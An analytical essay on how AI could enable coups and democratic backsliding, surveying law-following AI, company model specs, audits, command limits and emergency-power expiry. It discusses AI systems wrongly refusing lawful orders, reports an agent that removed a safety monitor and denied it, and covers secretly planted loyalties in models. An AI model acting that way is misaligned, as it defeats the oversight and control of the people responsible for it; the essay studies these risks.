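In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents in high-stakes settings, such as government, should refuse to break the law for the people they serve. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their principals but not bound by law. They argue that AI models can now read and reason about laws in ordinary language, so statutes need not be translated into computer code, as legal scholars once imagined. Such translation might work for a speed limit but not for a phrase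 such as "unreasonable search". They also propose that the law impose duties directly on AI agents.

The proposal would restore some of the restraint on carrying out illegal orders that is lost when AI replaces human officials. A human official who receives an illegal order has to think about prison, lawsuits and her conscience. An AI system faces no such personal consequences, so it will follow the law only if its developers train it to.

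Davidson and colleagues also recommend training AI to follow the law. Since planting secret loyalties in other AI systems may be legal, they want separate rules against it.

A popular president could not order a law-following AI system to cancel an election illegally, but his party could change the law. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's party won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010, adopted a new constitution the next year, and rewrote the electoral rules in its favour. A system that only followed the law would have helped with all of it. Requiring AI to follow the law is much better protection against a coup than against democratic backsliding. It would at least force the president to act through public votes, which take time and give opponents something to campaign against.

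### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

AI companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and use them in training. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks Claude to "refuse to assist with actions that would help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic makes the request. The passage compares Claude to a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the California Law Review, quotes it at length. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, whether courts, elections and the press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly.

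Anthropic lists a global takeover by a group of people, "including Anthropic employees or Anthropic itself", among the most catastrophic outcomes. If someone inside the company bypasses its official decision-making, Claude should no longer treat that person's instructions as legitimate. Claude may refuse as a conscientious objector, but it should not lie, sabotage work, or resist being corrected or shut down by legitimate overseers.

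OpenAI's rules rely less on the model's own judgement of legitimacy. The *Model Spec* (2025) contains "red-line principles" in which the company commits not to allow its models to be used for persecution, mass surveillance or "eroding participation in civic processes". These principles cover many of the tools an aspiring dictator would want, but they don't mention coups or illegitimate power. They are also commitments about how people may use the models, whereas Anthropic's passage is an instruction to the model about what to refuse. A separate set of rules, which neither users nor developers can override, requires the models to avoid breaking the law or contributing to catastrophes.

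OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The document now has five core values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the versions and found the red lines unchanged. A new passage bars the model from getting around a prohibition by delegating the task or acting indirectly. The model should warn people about consequences they have overlooked, but not replace their decisions with its own. It should also support efforts to oversee, correct or shut it down.

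OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while "remaining faithful to human intent and oversight". The company relies partly on broad access to protect against concentrated power. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) rejected AI "whose benefits or control are concentrated in the hands of a few" and favoured AI that more people can use and help shape.

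Neither approach protects against models that the published rules do not cover. Anthropic says that some of its models for specialised uses don't fully fit its constitution. A military model, or one that only a company's own researchers use, could have different rules. Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers to give the full rules for such models to several outside bodies and to publish a redacted version.

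### Do the models comply?

Written rules don't guarantee that AI models will follow them. Constantin reports that OpenAI admitted its models "do not yet fully reflect" the revised document. A week earlier, the company had said that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

The available data mostly cover how well models follow rules in general, rather than how they respond to seizures of power. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Jifan Zhang and colleagues gave twelve leading models situations in which two reasonable principles conflicted. They found more than 70,000 cases where the models' answers diverged significantly. In cases of strong disagreement, OpenAI's models were 5 to 13 times as likely to all break the company's own rules. Those models are now old, but the weakness is relevant to coups because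 a disputed election or a declared emergency would bring principles such as obedience to lawful authority and respect for voters into conflict.

Even a model that nearly always refuses can fail against a persistent user. Suppose it refuses 99 percent of requests to help plan a coup, and each rephrased request is an independent attempt. After 300 attempts, the plotter has a 95 percent chance of at least one success. If reviewers have a 5 percent chance of noticing each refused request and cutting him off, his chance of ever succeeding falls to

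0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 17 percent.

Davidson and colleagues recommend such reviews because a model may not recognise a plot from a single conversation. Lobbying is legal, and a search for security flaws looks much the same whether the user plans to fix them or exploit them. A reviewer who sees weeks of activity and knows the user's job has a better chance of telling the difference, provided the reviewer doesn't work for the plotter.

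The popular president could have the model retrained or buy another, so he probably wouldn't bother to trick it. The Pentagon set out to do the latter when Anthropic refused its terms. Anthropic says government regulation can legitimately influence its official decisions. If the president's party required AI companies to supply models that obeyed him, and Anthropic complied, Claude could object but should not resist the retraining. The model's refusal would then delay him only until the retraining was finished.

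### Who decides what is legitimate?

A model that judges legitimacy needs a standard, and for now AI companies write that standard. *The Enlightened Absolutists* objects that the document Anthropic calls a constitution is not really one, because the company "writes it, interprets it, enforces it, and can rewrite it tomorrow". A Lawfare article asks where the authority to issue such a document comes from, and points out that constitutions normally limit rulers to protect the people they rule.

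Requiring a company to publish every change to its AI's constitution before it takes effect would be more useful for now than making the document hard to amend. If the company replaced its rules with an instruction to obey its chief executive, legislators and customers would know in time to react. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks it is far too early to make that text hard to amend, because it is at best a second draft and circumstances will change quickly.

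Orbán's reforms in Hungary show how hard it is to decide when a model should refuse to help a government. A model that followed the law would have helped him, while one that used Anthropic's criteria might have refused because the reforms weakened the courts and the press. But then a company in San Francisco would have overruled a party with two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament. Orbán's opponents might have welcomed that refusal but been appalled if a model had blocked their own side's reforms.

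No rule about which orders a state's AI systems should refuse is neutral, but a legislature can narrow the disagreement. Nearly everyone in a democracy agrees that soldiers should not arrest legislators to prevent a vote, and that a president who loses an election has to leave. The legislature could write a short list of such abuses into law and require every AI system the state uses to refuse to take part in them. For everything else, the systems would follow the law as courts interpret it. The list would not stop a leader who gained power slowly without committing any of the listed abuses, so stopping such a leader would remain up to voters and judges.

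### When AI refuses a lawful order

Too much refusal is dangerous as well. Suppose a mob attacks a parliament and the elected government orders its robots to clear the building. If the robots mistook this for a coup and refused, the legislators would be left undefended. Plotters could also fake evidence to convince the robots that the lawful government was breaking the constitution. Anthropic says Claude should prefer raising concerns or declining a task to more drastic action, partly because Claude may be the target of deliberate deception, often lacks context, and could repeat the same mistake in many conversations at once.

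Shared errors would be especially serious in an army. If each of 1,000 human officers has a 1 percent chance of wrongly refusing a lawful order, about ten will refuse and the others can cover for them. If 1,000 robots run the same model and receive the same evidence, they may all refuse at once, so the same 1 percent error rate could leave the country without an army one time in a hundred.

Whoever decides when robots refuse orders would also have a veto over the elected government. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue that some advanced AI systems already act as independent centres of power. They propose treating AI as a fourth actor alongside the people, the state and businesses, with checks and balances among all four. An AI system that can block a government's orders needs a check on it too, whether or not one accepts the whole theory.

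The safest design would let the systems refuse to act in flagrant cases only, and would not let them fight anyone, because a mistaken refusal would usually be easier to reverse than a mistaken attack. A standing panel of judges could review a refusal within hours and order the systems to comply, although a president who had packed the courts would control the panel as well.

### Audits and security that bind the boss

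Rules for AI are of little use if an executive can secretly train a model to ignore them. Davidson and colleagues want independent auditors to check models for hidden loyalties, with access to the models' internal workings and training data. Ideally, the auditors would also see the training code and its full history of changes, because planting a loyalty may require unusual techniques that leave traces there. This access goes far beyond conversing with a model, which exposed few hidden behaviours in *AuditBench*. If a company won't give outsiders that much access, its own staff could do the deeper audit while outsiders do a more limited one.

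Security inside an AI company has to guard against its most senior people, since they can demand permissions that a junior engineer would never get. Davidson and colleagues suggest having different teams control different stages of development, even after AI can do the work, and having several people review all the code. Using a version of the model without safeguards could require approval from more than one person. Companies could avoid making such versions, though researchers who retrain a model for ordinary experiments may remove its safeguards by accident.

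A company can also give a finished model a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's internal numbers. Any change to the model would almost certainly change the code, so outside bodies that keep copies of it can later check that nobody has altered the model. This check can't detect a loyalty that someone planted before the fingerprint was taken. Finally, a team of insiders could test the safeguards by trying to plant a loyalty in realistic conditions without being caught.

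These measures slow research down. A leader who wants to remove a safeguard needs an excuse, and a large loss of productivity is a good one, so the measures that slow research least have a political advantage. Davidson and colleagues add that many people who would seize power if the chance arose might never go to great lengths to create that chance. Even a safeguard that a determined executive could remove might therefore stop most attempts.

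### Disclosure and whistleblowers

Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to disclose what their models can do, including models used only internally, and who is using large amounts of computing power and for what. When publishing this information would be dangerous, the companies should still share it with many of their employees, independent auditors, government officials and legislators from all major parties. Including the opposition matters most when the president is popular, because his own party may prefer not to know.

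Employees can reveal what official reports leave out if they won't lose their jobs for it. A 2025 California law protects some employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks, but it defines those risks mainly by deaths and financial damage from events such as attacks with biological weapons or a model escaping control. It wouldn't clearly protect an engineer who discovered that a model was secretly loyal to the company's chief executive but had not yet harmed anyone.

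Davidson and colleagues suggest configuring AI systems to alert independent bodies if someone asks for help with a coup. False alarms would be a problem. If a government's AI systems handled 10 million requests a day and wrongly flagged one harmless request in a million, they would send ten false reports every day. Investigators could handle that many, but they might soon stop taking the reports seriously.

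Regular publication is harder to undo than letting officials hold the information and decide when to release it. A president could classify future audits, dismiss inspectors and prosecute leakers, but people would still know what they had already read. They would also be warned if a monthly report suddenly stopped appearing.

### What the White House accord leaves out

The United States has begun to adopt some of these checks. On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

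The companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before the standards exist. An auditor who depends on the company for the next contract also has a reason to avoid unwelcome findings. Accountants face the same conflict of interest, but laws define their duties and make them liable for some failures. Amazon and Microsoft, which own a large share of the world's AI compute, are not among the six companies.

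The bigger omission is that none of the steps Reuters described limits how the president, the armed forces or the police may use AI. Internal controls could make it harder for a company executive to build a secret loyalty into an AI system, but they would not stop a president from openly ordering systems that obey him.

The accord would also fail the test of the popular president almost completely. Because it is voluntary, he would not need Congress to repeal anything. The companies could keep their auditors, and those with outside shareholders might have reasons to, but he could discourage them by favouring a competitor without auditors. If Congress wrote the same duties into law and let courts enforce them, he would need Congress to repeal them in a public vote.

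### Several suppliers and a limit on command

Davidson and colleagues recommend that armed forces use AI from several independent developers. In an army of ten brigades where a coup needs six, a chief executive whose company supplied every brigade could control all ten by making the AI secretly loyal to him. If three companies supplied four, three and three brigades, the head of any one company could control at most four.

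This does little against the popular president, who commands every brigade no matter who built it and could drop any supplier whose systems refused his orders. Davidson and colleagues argue that contracts should survive better than internal policies because a government can't change a supplier's terms by itself. But the dispute over Claude showed that a government can punish the supplier and buy elsewhere, so the limits would need to be in law.

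Limiting how many systems one person can command constrains the president more directly. Suppose a coup needs 2,000 robots, and each officer a plotter approaches has a 30 percent chance of reporting him.

| Most robots one officer may command | Officers needed, including the plotter | Chance that nobody reports the plot |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 70% |
| 500 | 4 | 34% |
| 200 | 10 | 4% |

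The limit restores some of the old need for many people's cooperation, though it slows decisions in war. But if the president can give orders to all ten officers, or replace them with loyal ones, the protection is weaker than the last row shows. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest requiring several senior officials to approve some orders, possibly with a veto for judges. This requirement could be limited to operations inside the country, where an army rarely needs to act within minutes.

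The limit is more likely to survive if it is built into the robots' software. If it is only a regulation, the president can suspend it quickly. If the software requires codes from officials whom he did not appoint and can't dismiss, he needs either their cooperation or a team of engineers to bypass the codes. The engineers could refuse or tell someone, and either would give the legislature time to respond.

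### Courts and legislatures with their own AI

A legislature that wants to examine how the executive uses AI will need AI as good as the executive's. Davidson and colleagues would share strategic and research capabilities with legislators, auditors and company employees, and with the public where that is safe. They would share the ability to design weapons less widely and have several public bodies oversee it. They would give powerful hacking tools first to people who secure important systems, and would supervise them because someone who finds a flaw could keep it secret to exploit later instead of fixing it.

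If the executive could switch off the legislature's access to AI, that access would fail when the legislature needed it most. In June 2026 a single letter from the Commerce Department made Anthropic disable its best models for everyone. A legislature would be safer if it had its own contracts with more than one supplier, a budget the president can't withhold, and computers in a building its own staff control. Courts would need the same, or they would depend on the government's experts to tell them whether the government's systems had broken the law.

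Even then, the popular president's party might not use the tools it had, just as Congress mostly deferred to the president in 2025. Giving the opposition its own right to use the tools and demand documents would help, because it could then act without a majority. Germany already lets a quarter of its parliament's members force an inquiry.

### Emergency powers that expire

A president could justify almost any use of AI in an emergency, so the powers he gains should expire unless renewed, and it matters who can renew them. American national emergencies lapse after a year, but the president can renew them himself, and presidents have renewed the 1979 emergency over Iran every year for more than four decades. In South Africa, a state of emergency ends after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, and each later extension needs the votes of 60 percent of its members.

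With an expiry date, the president needs votes for renewal, whereas his opponents would otherwise need a majority to stop him. If renewal requires 60 percent, slightly more than 40 percent of legislators can block it by doing nothing. This makes an expiry date one of the few safeguards that can still work when a hostile majority controls the legislature, though it would not have restrained a party as large as Orbán's in 2010.

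The expiry of emergency powers still depends on soldiers respecting it. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in South Korea in December 2024, 190 legislators got into the parliament building, some by climbing fences, and voted unanimously to end it. Yoon lifted it within hours. Many of the troops had been slow or reluctant to act, and Yoon was unpopular. Robots that obeyed his orders could have sealed the building before the vote.

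Designers could build the expiry date into such robots. Their authority to operate inside the country might lapse after two weeks unless the legislature sent a new code. To keep using them without a new code, the president would have to break the system, which is harder to present as ordinary politics than ignoring a deadline. An enemy could also disable the robots by blocking the codes, so the rule should not apply to defence against an invasion.

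### What middle powers could do

Other countries could act as a check that the president can't abolish, because they don't take his orders. *AGI and liberal democracy*, a series of online posts, discusses what "AI middle powers" might do to preserve liberal democracy. These are countries with some influence over AI but no leading developer, such as Britain, Japan or the Netherlands. They have reason to act both to prevent a dictatorship in the country that leads in AI and to protect their own democracies from dependence on that country.

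Their best leverage is over hardware. TSMC makes most advanced chips in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits. Their governments could agree in advance to stop sales to any country whose leader cancelled an election. But a ban would not affect chips already in American data centres, and the president could retaliate with tariffs or threaten to withdraw military protection, which Taiwan can hardly do without. The threat of a ban would therefore work better before a seizure of power than after one.

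Davidson and colleagues also suggest sharing decisions by treaty, and cite the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which the United States and Britain promised not to use the atomic bomb against others without each other's consent. But Congress, which had not known about the agreement, ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946, and Britain gave up its veto in 1948. By then the United States no longer needed British help. A similar treaty on AI would last longer if the middle powers kept supplying something the leading country could not replace, and if that country's legislature had approved the terms.

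Building a rival AI project would give the middle powers more independence, and they may not have long to start one. Anthropic is now spending about $40 billion a year on computing. Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea together produce roughly $20 trillion a year, so they could match that with 0.2 percent of their output. If the cost of keeping up quadrupled every year, it would take 0.8 percent next year and 3.2 percent the year after, which is more than some of them spend on defence.

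Protecting the middle powers' own institutions would cost much less. A country could run its courts, tax office and police on models that it hosts itself, including open-weight ones a few months behind the best. These services would then keep working if a foreign government cut off access, as the American order of June 2026 tried to do to every foreign user of Anthropic's newest models. Slightly weaker AI would be enough for most public services, but not for checking a foreign company's systems for secret loyalties. For that, the middle powers would still need some access to frontier models, which they could ask for as a condition of selling the machines that make the chips.
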